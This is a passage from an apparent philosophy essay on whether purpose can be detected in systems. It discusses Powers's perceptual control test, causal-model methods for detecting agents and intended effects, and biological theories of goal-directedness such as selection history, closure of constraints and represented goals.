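When the skin reading is "cold" and the lizard still gives "warm place" a probability of 0.9, F is 2.08. If the lizard revises that probability to 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires, the penalty disappears and F falls to 1.71. To reduce F further, the lizard has to change the reading, for example by moving into the sun. If the reading becomes "warm" and the lizard updates its belief again, F falls to 0.20. Perception and action thus both reduce F. The lizard's need for warmth enters the calculation as an expectation of being warm.

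The general argument uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system statistically from its surroundings. A lizard's blanket might consist of its senses and muscles. Someone who knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. Friston argues that if a system keeps such a boundary and stays within its usual range of states, its internal states will on average change as if they were updating beliefs about the outside. Researchers still dispute how many systems meet the mathematical conditions.

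Critics object to concluding that a system is purposive because it can be modelled as if it were. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the Markov blanket began as a tool for calculation, used to identify which variables in a model can be ignored when estimating another. Some advocates of the free energy principle treat it instead as a physical boundary, across which the organism itself draws inferences. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone can't justify this reinterpretation, which needs further philosophical assumptions. Supposing that it can confuses the model with the system being modelled. Similarly, the fact that astronomers predict orbits by solving equations doesn't show that planets solve them.

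Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston replied in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) that the principle is a map of things that behave as if they had maps of their own. Scientists who use it make inferences about a system that looks as though it is making inferences. Since they claim only that the system looks this way, they don't mistake a feature of the model for a feature of the lizard.

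This answers the charge of confusion. However, if the principle claims only that organisms behave as if they were inferring, the critics can accept it, but it can't show that the lizard has beliefs or aims. Pendulum clocks that fall into step because they hang from the same beam also fit this as-if description in a minimal sense, as Friston and several colleagues accepted in 2018, when they reserved a richer kind of inference for organisms.

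Other defenders concede less. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson argue that an idealised model can still describe something real. No surface is frictionless, yet a model of frictionless motion captures something true about how bodies move. They are right that a poor literal match doesn't prove a model is merely a useful fiction, but we would still need independent evidence of which parts of the model correspond to something in the organism.

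*Active Inference* (2026) proposes using this framework to characterise agency in AI systems, and requires that an agent's mental states causally explain its actions. An as-if description can't guarantee that they do, because a system might behave as though beliefs guided it when nothing inside it functions as a belief.

More specific theories do describe what is inside. According to predictive coding, for example, some nerve cells carry predictions and others carry the errors in those predictions. Brain recordings could support or undermine this. If they supported it, we would have good reason to say that the brain performs something like the inference. But that reason would come from the recordings, since the general principle could describe the animal just as well without such cells.

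## Can an experiment tell a purposive system from one that only looks purposive?

In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed 102 volunteers at university open days a 32-second video of two people at a whiteboard, each with a pen through one end of a pair of knotted rubber bands. The person on the right moved a pen about, while the person on the left followed a secret instruction to keep the knot over a dot in the middle of the board. None of the volunteers correctly guessed the instruction. Common guesses were that the person on the left had to draw something, copy the person on the right, or do the opposite.

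"Do the opposite" is wrong, but it fits the video almost perfectly. The knot sits midway between the pens, so it stays over the dot only while the pens are on opposite sides of the dot and equally far from it. Keeping the knot in place and mirroring the other hand therefore produce the same movements, and we couldn't tell which was the goal however long we watched.

A simple experiment can show whether a participant is trying to keep the knot in place or only mirroring the other person's hand. Cziko (2000), in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, suggests holding up a book so that the participant can see the knot but not the hand. Someone mirroring the hand should then fail, but the participant keeps the knot in place without difficulty. Unlike an observer, an experimenter can create a situation in which two models predict different behaviour.

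Records are especially misleading when a system holds something steady. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a controller that raises its output when the variable it senses is too low and lowers it when that variable is too high. The sensed variable is the sum of the output and a random disturbance. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the output correlated at −0.999 with the disturbance, which the controller can't sense, and at 0.002 with the variable it senses.

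This happens because the error determines how fast the output changes, not its level. The output rises through each level about as often as it falls through it, so the error at a given moment can't be inferred from the output's level. Similarly, in a well-heated house, fuel use follows the outdoor temperature while the indoor temperature barely changes. Someone with only these records might conclude that the heating responds to the weather and not to the indoor temperature.

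### Powers's test

*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes a test for finding what a system controls. The experimenter guesses a variable, works out how much a disturbance would change it if the system did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes about as much as expected, the guess was wrong, and the experimenter tries another. If the system's own action cancels most of the change, the experimenter keeps the guess and then stops the system from sensing the variable, which should end the control.

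Suppose we guess that a thermostat controls room temperature. We open a window on a cold day, the heater runs for longer, and the room stays near 20 degrees, which fits the guess. Then we put a lamp next to the thermostat, warming the air around it by 5 degrees. The heater now stays off until the room has cooled to 15 degrees, and then holds it there. A better guess is that the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor. The torpedo that follows a decoy is a similar case. Powers concludes that control systems in general control what they sense, and vary what they do to control it.

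The check on sensing matters because a nail also resists disturbances. It keeps a picture in place when someone pushes the picture, but it has no sensor to cover and uses no energy. Kennaway also contrasts control with a ball in a bowl. Under a steady push, the ball settles away from the centre, at a distance proportional to the push, whereas his controller brings the variable it controls all the way back while the disturbance is still acting.

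In one of Powers's experiments, the participant watched four short bars on a screen, each moved up and down by its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four by the same amount, but the first and third went in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. Powers asked the participant to choose one bar and hold it steady.

Powers identified the chosen bar by comparing how much each bar moved with how much it would have moved if the handle and the disturbance had varied independently. He expressed the result as a stability factor, which is zero when there is no control and negative when behaviour steadies the bar. The factor was typically between −4 and −9 for a controlled bar. For the others it was between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. Covering the chosen bar with cardboard ended the control, while covering the other three had no effect.

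The correlations were as misleading as Kennaway's. The participant was watching the controlled bar, but the handle's correlation with that bar was usually below 0.1. Its correlation with the invisible disturbance to the bar was usually above 0.99 in absolute value. A researcher using these correlations to find what the participant was responding to would probably have ruled out the controlled bar first.

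Participants could also control more abstract things, such as the difference in height between two bars or whether three bars lay in a straight line. Powers counted 16 possibilities. The apparatus allowed any of them, and the handle always affected all of them, so he concluded that the person must determine which one to control.

The same reasoning applies to a rat that gets a food pellet for every ten presses of a lever. Suppose it controls its feeding rate, keeping it at two pellets a minute. It will press 20 times a minute, or 40 if each pellet takes 20 presses. If each pellet still takes ten presses but the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat will press only ten times a minute, and with two free pellets it will stop. Powers reports that real animals do press faster when food takes more presses, and stop when enough of it is free, although very demanding schedules add complications.

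### Side effects that look like goals

Most of a system's effects on its surroundings are unrelated to what it controls. Powers calls these "irrelevant side effects", and an observer can easily mistake one for the goal. The kangaroos drawn by the pen on the left are an example. Willett and colleagues built a computer model whose only goal was to keep the knot in place, and gave it the recorded movements of the pen on the right. The model reproduced the left pen's movements, including the outline of the kangaroos, with a correlation of 0.98.

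The model fitted best when its target was slightly to one side of the dot. Willett and colleagues realised that the person on the left had been looking at the board from an angle, so the knot appeared to be over the dot when it wasn't quite. This supports Powers's view that people control what they perceive.

The good fit shows that keeping the knot in place is enough to explain the drawing, but not that it was the only goal. A model that mirrored the other pen would have fitted about as well, and we need the book to rule out that model. We also know the instruction, so the video is a fair test of the guessers. Even in a second study, online, only 13 per cent of people new to the demonstration guessed correctly. In a third, telling people to watch the knot made almost no difference. Five out of 40 were right, compared with four out of 39 who had watched the pen.

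A single action may also serve several goals at different levels. In Cziko's example, Mr Smith is walking down the street to buy a newspaper so that he can check share prices, which he does so that he can retire at 60. If he turns round when told that the shop has sold out but a machine in the other direction has papers left, that is evidence he wanted a newspaper. To find out why he wanted one, we would have to change something else, perhaps by telling him the share prices.

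### Drawing the causes

Compagno and Zennaro propose a method in which the investigator first works out what the data would look like if no agent were involved. The method uses causal graphs, diagrams with a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the graph for a heated room, the weather and the heater each have an arrow to the temperature. No arrow connects the weather and the heater, and nothing in the graph affects both. If the graph is right and complete, the weather and the heater should be independent, meaning that the heater is on equally often in good weather and bad.

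Two variables can also be correlated without an arrow between them. Ice-cream sales and shark attacks rise together because hot weather increases both. To test whether ice cream attracts sharks, one could intervene, which means setting a variable by hand and deleting every arrow into it. In Compagno's example, he gives away ice cream all year, so the amount people get no longer depends on the weather. The extra ice cream in winter brings no extra attacks.

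Researchers usually intervene to learn about causes, and their models leave out why they intervened. Compagno wants to explain the intervention itself. Someone turns on a heater because of what would happen if they didn't, so he and Zennaro model the action as depending on an outcome that never occurred.

In their simulation, the weather is bad (0) or good (1) with equal probability. Without an agent, the heater is off (0) or on (1) with equal probability, whatever the weather. The temperature is the sum of the two numbers, plus a negligible amount of noise. The agent works out what the temperature would be without any intervention, then turns the heater on if that temperature is below 0.5 and off otherwise. The four rows below are equally likely.

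| Weather | Heater without the agent | Temperature without the agent | Heater as the agent sets it | Actual temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Off | 0 | On | 1 |
| Bad | On | 1 | Off | 0 |
| Good | Off | 1 | Off | 1 |
| Good | On | 2 | Off | 1 |

Without the agent, the heater is on half the time in both good and bad weather. With the agent, it is on in half of the bad-weather cases and none of the good-weather ones, or about 2,500 of 10,000 samples. Compagno and Zennaro's statistical tests detected a dependence between weather and heater only in the data with the agent.

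In the last column, the room is cold in a quarter of cases with the agent, as often as without one. When the heater would have come on by itself in bad weather, the agent turns it off because the room would be warm enough, which makes the room cold. The only improvement is that the room is never too hot. Compagno and Zennaro deliberately allow for agents whose rules are far from ideal, so this isn't an error in the method. But it means the method detects whether an action depends on an outcome, not whether the action achieves anything.

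A "structural final model" represents the agent with two copies of the causal graph. One copy, which nobody observes, describes what would have happened without the agent, and the other describes what did happen. Both have the same background conditions, so the weather is the same in each. An arrow runs from the temperature in the unobserved copy to the heater in the observed one. The weather affects what the temperature would have been, which affects what the agent does, so the actual heater depends on the weather. The arrows between the copies all run in one direction, so the model has no causal loop.

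This construction assumes that the agent knows the true causal graph, without which it couldn't work out what would happen. It also assumes that background conditions change slowly compared with the agent. Otherwise, the weather might change before the heater was on.

The investigator's graph may also be wrong. Suppose an outdoor sensor turns the heater on in half of the bad-weather cases and never in good weather. The records of weather and heater would look the same as if the heater depended on the expected temperature. Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge that an unexpected dependence could mean either that the graph is missing an arrow or that there is an agent, and that concluding there is an agent requires confidence in the graph. An experiment could help, for instance by warming the room with a second heater in bad weather. A heater that depends on the expected temperature should then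 stay off, while one that depends only on the weather should still turn on in about half of the cases.

### Which effect is the goal?

Even when everyone agrees that somebody is acting, it can also be hard to tell what they are acting for. Smoking both gives pleasure and leaves tar in the lungs, so records of who smokes won't easily show which of these effects people smoke for.

In Compagno and Zennaro's second simulation, smoking increases both pleasure and tar, and the agent smokes whenever pleasure exceeds a threshold. Their equations imply that it smokes about 60 per cent of the time. If an experimenter fixes tar at zero, the smoking doesn't change, because the agent's rule doesn't depend on tar. If the experimenter fixes pleasure at zero, the agent stops smoking, because pleasure never reaches the threshold.

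Records of behaviour are sometimes enough to identify a purpose. In Compagno's example of a heated room, someone who cares only about a low electricity bill will leave the heating off even in bad weather, unlike someone who wants the room warm. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) argues that an experimenter more often has to interfere with the effects of the behaviour. For example, taking up a sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which helps them live longer. It also wins them medals. If they keep training after being barred from competitions, they probably weren't training for the medals.

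A purpose is harder to identify when one effect depends on another. If people who train have to lose weight to get fit, preventing the weight loss also prevents the fitness. Compagno suggests putting them on a diet without protein, assuming that they will still lose weight but won't get fit. If they keep training, they weren't doing it for fitness or for anything that fitness leads to, and weight loss becomes a better guess.

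The method can miss real goals. An athlete who hasn't heard about the ban will keep training for medals that nobody will award. Another may train for both medals and fitness, when either alone would be enough. Removing one at a time would then change nothing, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither was a goal.

An action can also depend on effects that nobody wants. Many people would turn the heating up if it cost less, but they don't heat the house in order to get a bill. An experiment that changes an effect therefore has to test which way the action changes, as well as whether it changes. People usually do less of something when it no longer serves their goal, and more of it when it no longer has an unwanted effect.

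### Changing what the action does

Someone who wants a warm room will use more heating if an open window lets the warmth out, and less if the sun warms the room. If the heater breaks, they will eventually leave it alone and find a blanket. A thermostat compensates for the window and the sun as reliably as a person does, but it will go on signalling a broken heater indefinitely.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule that determines their actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose an electrician rewires a house so that "on" cools the room instead of heating it. An ordinary thermostat set to 20 degrees will turn the cooling on when the room is colder than that and keep it on, while a person would soon learn to use the switch the other way round.

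This criterion separates the ordinary thermostat from the householder, but a thermostat could pass with a simple addition, such as a rule to try the opposite setting whenever the error had grown for ten minutes. Even simpler systems can appear to adapt. When Powers reversed the effect of his handle in the middle of its range, people skipped quickly across the reversed part to where the handle worked normally again, and a computer simulation with a fixed rule did the same. Kenton and colleagues' criterion therefore seems to pick out a more flexible kind of control, and someone who doubts that the ordinary thermostat has a purpose could equally doubt that the improved one does.

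### Agents that leave no trace

The tests can also miss an agent. Someone who always sets the heater exactly as it would have been without them is acting, but the data are the same as if nobody were there. Compagno and Zennaro accept that their method can't detect such an agent. They connect the case with an old philosophical puzzle about the difference between an anaesthetised arm that falls and an arm that its owner lowers at the same speed.

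An agent who sets the heater at random, as if to hide, will also leave it independent of the weather. This may still change how often the heater is on, which would reveal the agent, unless the agent matches the usual frequency.

These agents can't be detected from the variables in the model, but other measurements could reveal them. A recording of muscle activity would probably distinguish the arm that someone lowers from the one that falls, and a camera would show a hand on the heater's switch. Still, the cases show that failing a test is poor evidence that a system has no purpose. This is also true of Powers's test, which detects only goals that involve holding some variable near a chosen value or pattern, and only if the experimenter thinks of the right variable.

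### Control or purpose?

A thermostat passes Powers's test for controlling the temperature at its sensor. It also looks like an agent under Compagno and Zennaro's method, because it makes the heater depend on the weather. It passes their test for intended effects too, since changing the temperature changes what the heater does, but changing the heating bill does not.

In his earlier work, Compagno said that the investigator must decide in advance whether something is an action. The 2026 paper describes detecting agents, but the thermostat counts as an agent only because it was missing from the graph. If an engineer adds the thermostat and its wiring to the graph, and tracks the room minute by minute to avoid a causal loop, the graph predicts the heater's dependence on the weather and no agent is left to detect. The two cases differ only in where the modeller drew the edge of the system, since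 the device and the data are the same.

We could add a householder to the graph in the same way. Compagno and Zennaro object that this would reduce the agent to a mechanism and erase the distinction between what an agent does and what happens by itself. Their objection is a good reason to leave people out of the graph if we already believe in that distinction, but the data don't justify leaving out the householder while including the thermostat.

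Powers's test doesn't depend on a graph with the controller left out. A system that passes would counteract a range of disturbances, including some that have never happened, and would stop doing so if it couldn't sense their effects. Stones, nails and sliding pucks fail, however well a finalistic model predicts them. Whether a system passes is as objective as any other fact about what it would do if someone interfered with it.

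Powers goes further and says that "purpose" is another name for the reference signal in a living control system, the internal standard against which the system compares what it senses. The experiments show that the system uses such a standard, but not that having one is the same as having a purpose. The 1943 definition went beyond the facts about feedback in much the same way.

Cziko, who largely agrees with Powers, thinks a driver and a cruise control differ fundamentally in where their standards come from. Both can hold a car at 65 miles an hour through hills and headwinds, and both pass the test. But buttons change the cruise control's target speed, while a passenger who wants the driver to slow down has to ask, and the driver may speed up out of annoyance. On Powers's theory, a person's standards come from higher-level control systems in the same nervous system. During a fever, for example,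 people shiver even though they are warmer than usual, because the body has raised the temperature it maintains.

Experiments could also reveal when one control system, rather than a user, sets the standard for another, by showing what changes the standard and what doesn't. But an engineer could build the same arrangement into a thermostat, by making it lower its own setting whenever the month's energy bill is running high and sealing the box so that nobody can reach the dial.

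Further experiments on what the device senses can't settle whether control gives it a purpose. The theorems about trivial goals already assume that the theorist knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, and even that knowledge doesn't rule out the trivial goals. Experiments can eliminate candidates from a list someone has proposed, such as the room, the sensor and the bill. If two people agree about all the results but disagree about whether control is enough for purpose, they will need an argument about what else purpose could require.

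## What could make a system purposive, however it is modelled?

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, distinguishes what makes something goal-directed from how people can tell that it is. People usually tell by watching it, just as they recognise water by its look and taste, but what makes something water is its chemical composition. Realists about purpose, who think some systems have purposes regardless of how anyone describes them, need a similar account of what makes a system purposive. Philosophers and biologists have looked for one in a system's history, how it maintains itself, its surroundings, what it represents, and what is good for it.

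### The pendulum problem

Friction brings a swinging pendulum to rest at its lowest point, whatever height it starts from and even if a gust of wind disturbs it on the way. Yet hardly anyone thinks the pendulum has the goal of hanging straight down.

This is awkward for a definition that Ernest Nagel and others developed from cybernetics, because the pendulum meets it. On this definition, a goal-directed system is plastic, meaning that it can reach the same state from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent, meaning that it makes up for disturbances. The definition works well for the water in a mammal's blood. If the proportion strays from about 90 per cent, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the proportion is back to normal.

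Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, considers several extra conditions on goal-directedness that might exclude the pendulum. One is that at least two independent variables govern the system. But a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature meets this condition, and it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Another condition is that the system has two independent restoring forces, like those from the kidneys and muscles, but a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also has two. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond only to the water in the blood and not to each other.

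Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbing and restoring forces must come from the system's own structure, not just from the laws of nature. A steam engine's governor, for example, controls the speed only while a linkage connects it to the engine. But a marble in a bowl also depends on structure, because it rolls back only while the bowl has sides. Requiring a complicated causal connection doesn't help either. Bedau imagines an apparatus of linked pendulums, magnets and rubber bands in which the temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The apparatus has no goal, even though it is extremely complicated.

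These examples work less well against a requirement that the system sense its own error. Tugby notes that pendulums and marbles contain no negative feedback, and Powers's test excludes them because they have no sensor to cover. But one could add a camera that tracks a pendulum's bob and an electromagnet that pulls it back to the centre. Many people would then say the apparatus has a goal, but they would probably be assuming that somebody built it for a reason. If it had come together by accident, like the thermostat in the scrapyard, it would be harder to say why a camera should give it a purpose.

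### Is the goal good for anything?

On Bedau's theory, a system is goal-directed only if its behaviour is good for something. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, but a pendulum's return to rest need not benefit anything. Bedau concludes that the pendulum lacks this kind of value, not complexity. He presents value as at least part of what is missing, so it is a necessary condition and not a complete definition.

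His best case is the marble in the bowl. Suppose an animal has an organ in which something like a marble rolls in something like a bowl, and the animal keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. Or suppose people use a marble in a bowl to test how steady various surfaces are. In both cases the marble now contributes to a goal, although it rolls exactly as it did before, so its movements can't be what made the difference.

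In Bedau's sense, X is good for Y if X promotes or forms part of Y's own interests, which don't depend on what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant, even though a plant presumably wants nothing. The vortex in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but Bedau denies that water is good for it, because a vortex has no interests.

The organ example adds a beneficiary and a living body at the same time. Bedau points out that a marble and bowl could also be part of a complicated solar system without acquiring a goal. This shows that belonging to a larger system isn't enough, but a solar system doesn't keep itself alive as an animal does. Someone who thinks that living organisation creates goals would therefore reach the same conclusions about both examples without mentioning value.

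The hardest cases for the theory are goals that do nobody any good. A smoker may go to a lot of trouble to get a cigarette, and a man may ruin himself to spite his brother. One could reply that getting what one wants is always good in some way, but then the wanting seems to create the goal, and the value only follows from the wanting.

Bedau also acknowledges that explaining why plants have interests and vortices don't would require a theory of value. He thinks realism about value is easier to defend for plants than in ethics, because a botanist can find out whether a plant is healthy. But his theory only links goals to value, so if people project value onto nature, they project goals too. His theory therefore supports realism about purpose only for someone who is already a realist about interests.

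### What the past explains

Natural selection offers a way to explain what a part is for without first deciding what is good. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this kind of theory in terms of evolution. Roughly, the function of a trait is the effect that led selection to favour it in earlier organisms. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals to survive, so the function of a heart is to pump. Tugby adds that Wright's definition can also cover artefacts, since people make certain chairs because they are comfortable to sit on.

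The theory is strongest when it explains malfunction. A badly diseased heart can't pump blood, and neither can a wooden spoon, but only the heart is defective. This difference is easy to explain if hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped, but much harder to explain from present behaviour, since neither object is pumping. An organ's history can also show that the obvious guess about its function is wrong. According to one hypothesis that Tugby mentions, selection originally favoured bones because they stored minerals such as phosphate, not because they supported the body.

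Sea turtles are a harder case for the theory that a trait's function is what it was selected for. They dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, but selection may not have favoured flippers for digging. Tugby thinks some functions have no history of selection at all. The theory may also imply that the eyes of fish that live in darkness have the function of seeing, even though that function has lapsed.

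A function in this sense can also differ from a goal. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, and Wright reported that experiments with artificial lights show they do this to keep the light around them roughly constant. Okasha thinks selection probably favoured the movement because of something correlated with light level, such as avoiding predators. The movement's function may therefore be to avoid predators, even though its goal is to keep the light constant.

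In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) object that explaining goals by selection attributes them to the wrong thing. A trait's effects explain its existence only across many generations, so the goal would belong to the lineage rather than the individual animal. They also argue that selection presupposes organisms that can already survive and reproduce, and that purpose begins with this ability. The second argument is weaker, because a selection theorist can accept that selection requires such organisms but deny that surviving is already a purpose.

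An exact duplicate that forms by accident is the hardest case for any historical theory. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a perfect physical copy of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman's heart beats, and he would die if it stopped. But he has no ancestors, so on the selection theory his heart has no function and can't malfunction.

Selection theorists can consistently accept this result because they already hold that functions depend on history, much as a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery if the wrong person printed it. But if Swampman and Davidson behave alike and only one of them has purposes, then having purposes in this sense makes no difference to what a system does next.

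### Keeping oneself going

Mossio and Bich base purpose on how a system works now. Their theory relies on constraints, which are structures that channel a process and stay the same while it runs. An enzyme speeds up a reaction without turning into the product, and a blood vessel directs the flow of blood. In most physical systems, the constraints come from outside. For example, a slope guides a rolling ball, but the ball does nothing to maintain the slope.

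In an organism, constraints maintain one another. The heart drives the blood that keeps the lungs alive, and the lungs supply the oxygen without which the heart would fail. Mossio and Bich call this closure of constraints. A system has it if its constraints depend on one another for their existence, because each helps to channel the processes that produce or maintain the others. They identify the goal of such a system with the conditions of its own existence. It has to behave in certain ways or it will cease to exist, which gives it a standard of success that no user or observer supplied. (Some philosophers deny that facts about what keeps a system going can amount to a standard it ought to meet.)

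The theory's strongest example is a living cell, which makes the enzymes and membrane it needs to keep making more of both. A household thermostat doesn't have a purpose of this kind, because nothing it does makes or repairs its metal strip. The scrapyard thermostat with a part that cracks in the cold comes closer, because its heating preserves a part it needs to keep heating. But that is only one part, which falls far short of a whole set of parts that maintain one another.

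Swampman seems to qualify. According to Mossio and Bich, closure means that a system maintains itself, not that it generated itself in the first place. They don't discuss accidental duplicates, but Swampman's organs would keep each other alive from his first minute.

The water cycle is a harder case. Rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, and water evaporates from the lakes to form clouds, which bring more rain. Each stage keeps the next one going, and some philosophers accept that the cycle has a goal. Mossio and Bich disagree, because the shape of the land guides the water and the cycle doesn't make the land. Rivers do dig their beds, but the water would circulate even if they didn't.

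A candle flame is harder to exclude. It vaporises its own fuel, keeps itself hot enough to burn, and draws in fresh oxygen. Researchers disagree about whether flames and hurricanes produce any of their own constraints. Mossio and Bich accept that flames and hurricanes have purposes in a minimal sense if they do. Bedau's judgement about the bath vortex counts against this, and many people would conclude that a theory that gives a flame purposes has left something out.

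The theory also fits some purposes badly. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn, then die soon afterwards, and a firefighter may risk death to save a stranger. Mossio and Bich allow that systems larger than an organism, such as symbioses and ecosystems, may have closure. So one could try treating the salmon and its offspring as a single system, but that wouldn't help with the firefighter.

### A guide in the surroundings

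McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, propose that a goal-directed system is guided from outside, by a larger field that surrounds it. The sound spreading from a ship guides a homing torpedo, and a gradient of food in the water guides a bacterium. Water resistance and imperfect steering keep turning the bacterium off course, but the field is present wherever it strays, so on average it still moves towards more food. This is how the theory explains persistence. It also explains plasticity, because the bacterium can start from anywhere in the field.

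Its best example is a fruit fly embryo. The genes in each cell contain no information by themselves about where in the embryo that cell is. Cells secrete molecules whose concentration varies along the length of the embryo, and these gradients help determine where the segments, head and limbs will form. The embryo reliably develops into an adult fly, with many errors corrected along the way, and nothing in it needs to contain a representation of the adult fly.

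Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, argue that goals of this kind don't require any gap in the laws of nature. On their view, an acorn can aim at becoming an oak even if it is already determined that a squirrel will eat it, as happens to most acorns. Their analogy is a helium balloon drifting around a room. The atoms are free to move anywhere inside the balloon as it carries them along, even if the laws of physics determine every collision. Similarly, a field can direct where something goes overall without dictating each of its movements. If they are right, determinism is no reason to deny that purposes are real.

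The pendulum is a problem for field theory because it seems to meet the theory's condition for goal-directedness. The bob hangs in a much larger gravitational field, comes back after every push, and can start from either side. McShea and Babcock say that a thrown ball lacks persistence, since a gust can blow it off its path. But the ball still reaches the ground, so whether it is persistent depends on which outcome one asks about. A defender can reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Tugby considers the idea that a marble in a bowl has a little of it and a homing missile has much more. This is coherent, but a defender who accepts it must give up the intuition that made the pendulum a problem, which is that a pendulum isn't goal-directed at all.

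Human plans are hard for the theory to explain for another reason. McShea and Babcock describe someone who intends to clear the pine cones from a front yard, stops for a snack, answers a message, and eventually finishes. No field outside this person guides them towards a tidy yard. McShea and Babcock suggest that fields in the nervous system may be involved, but the guidance would then come from inside the person, which makes the theory more like one based on representation.

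### Representing a goal

The plan to clear the yard seems to guide the gardener because it represents a yard without pine cones. In 1976 the philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued that the core idea of goal-directedness is wanting to achieve something. He thought a broader version of the idea covers any process that results from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel objected that whatever turns a tadpole into a frog is nothing like a belief or a desire. Okasha agrees about the tadpole but thinks a related condition is the most promising available, namely that a system is goal-directed if it has an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. The representation need not be conscious.

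This theory deals best with goals that can't be reached. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. Like Taylor's dog with its missing bone, the salmon can't be following signals from its goal. But an animal can represent something that is no longer there, and that representation can explain what the animal is trying to reach.

Okasha also shows that biologists attribute goals in at least three ways. Physiologists may mean the end that a process reliably reaches, such as a normal body temperature. Researchers on animal minds usually mean that behaviour comes from something like beliefs and desires. An insect that flies towards a light by instinct has a goal in the first sense but not the second. Evolutionary biologists treat organisms as if they were agents pursuing survival and reproduction. They may say that a rat kills her malformed young because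 she knows they won't survive, without meaning that she literally knows this.

Experiments can help show whether an animal represents its goal. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food after researchers have made the food unattractive to it, the rat is probably acting from habit. When hunting, *Portia* spiders seem to study the ground before taking a detour around an obstacle. Experiments indicate that they follow a simple rule about the horizontal lines in their field of view, although they look as if they are planning a route.

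It is less clear what makes an inner state represent a goal. A thermostat's dial setting corresponds to 20 degrees and helps to cause what the heater does. If that is enough, every thermostat represents its goal. One influential answer, which Millikan and Neander helped to develop, is that what a state represents depends on what its underlying mechanisms were selected to do. On that view, Swampman has no representations and therefore no goals, so the representational theory faces the same hardest case as the historical theory.

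Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to explain goals without relying on selection or explicit representation. They start with attractors, states that a system tends towards from a range of starting points, as a ball tends towards the bottom of a valley. But if every attractor were a goal, no system could ever fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

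They therefore set three requirements for how an action unfolds. It must start out directed towards the goal, be able to adapt to disturbances and obstacles, and end appropriately. To end appropriately, the agent must move on to something else if it succeeds, and try again, change its method, or give up and turn to another goal if it fails. A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme doesn't meet the third requirement.

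Their main example is a mistake that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy in one place, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it somewhere else while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant often searches in the old place. Barandiaran and Rama count this as a genuine error because the infant was trying to find the toy and the habit of going to the old place interfered. Infants also look at other people more often just after a failed search, which suggests they had expected to find the toy.

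An engineer could presumably build a robot that retries, changes its method and moves on. Barandiaran and Rama would still deny that the robot had a purpose of its own, because they also require an agent's goals to belong to a network of habits that maintains itself and could break down. They accept that artefacts may be goal-directed, but hold that designers and users assign the goals. Their reason for excluding the robot is close to Mossio and Bich's reason for excluding artefacts in general.

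### Five cases

The table applies each theory to five cases, with Swampman as the accidental duplicate. An "s" marks a verdict that the authors state about the case or about a group it clearly belongs to, such as artefacts or organisms. An "i" marks a verdict inferred from the theory's condition.

| Theory | Pendulum coming to rest | Heat-seeking missile | Bacterium climbing a sugar gradient | Person | Accidental duplicate |
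|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection history | No (i) | Yes, through its makers' choices (i) | Yes (i) | Yes (i) | No (i) |
| Closure of constraints (Mossio and Bich) | No (i) | Only a purpose from outside (s) | Yes (s) | Yes (s) | Yes (i) |
| Surrounding field (McShea and Babcock) | Yes, slightly (i) | Yes (s) | Yes (s) | Yes (s) | Yes (i) |
| Represented goal (Okasha) | No (i) | Unclear (i) | Debatable (s) | Yes (s) | Depends on what fixes representation (i) |
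| Self-maintaining habits (Barandiaran and Rama) | No (i) | Only a purpose from outside (s) | Probably not (i) | Yes (s) | Yes (i) |
| Value (Bedau) | No (s) | Yes (s) | Yes (i) | Yes (s) | Yes (i) |

The theories give the same answer only for the person, and for different reasons. The value theory probably counts the missile as purposive because its steering benefits the people who fire it. Field theory counts it because it flies through the heat that spreads from its target, whether or not anyone benefits. Barandiaran and Rama's theory may not count the bacterium, because it concerns habits that depend on a nervous system, although they would agree that the bacterium's metabolism maintains itself.

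### Does the disagreement concern the world or the word?

Someone who adopts one of these theories can investigate whether a system has a purpose, as they would many other scientific questions. A selection theorist can compare related species to learn what a trait did for their ancestors. A biochemist can check whether a cell makes the enzymes it depends on, and a microbiologist can put a bacterium in water with no sugar gradient and see whether it stops swimming in a consistent direction. Some evidence is relevant even to the value theory, such as whether sugar helps the bacterium stay healthy.

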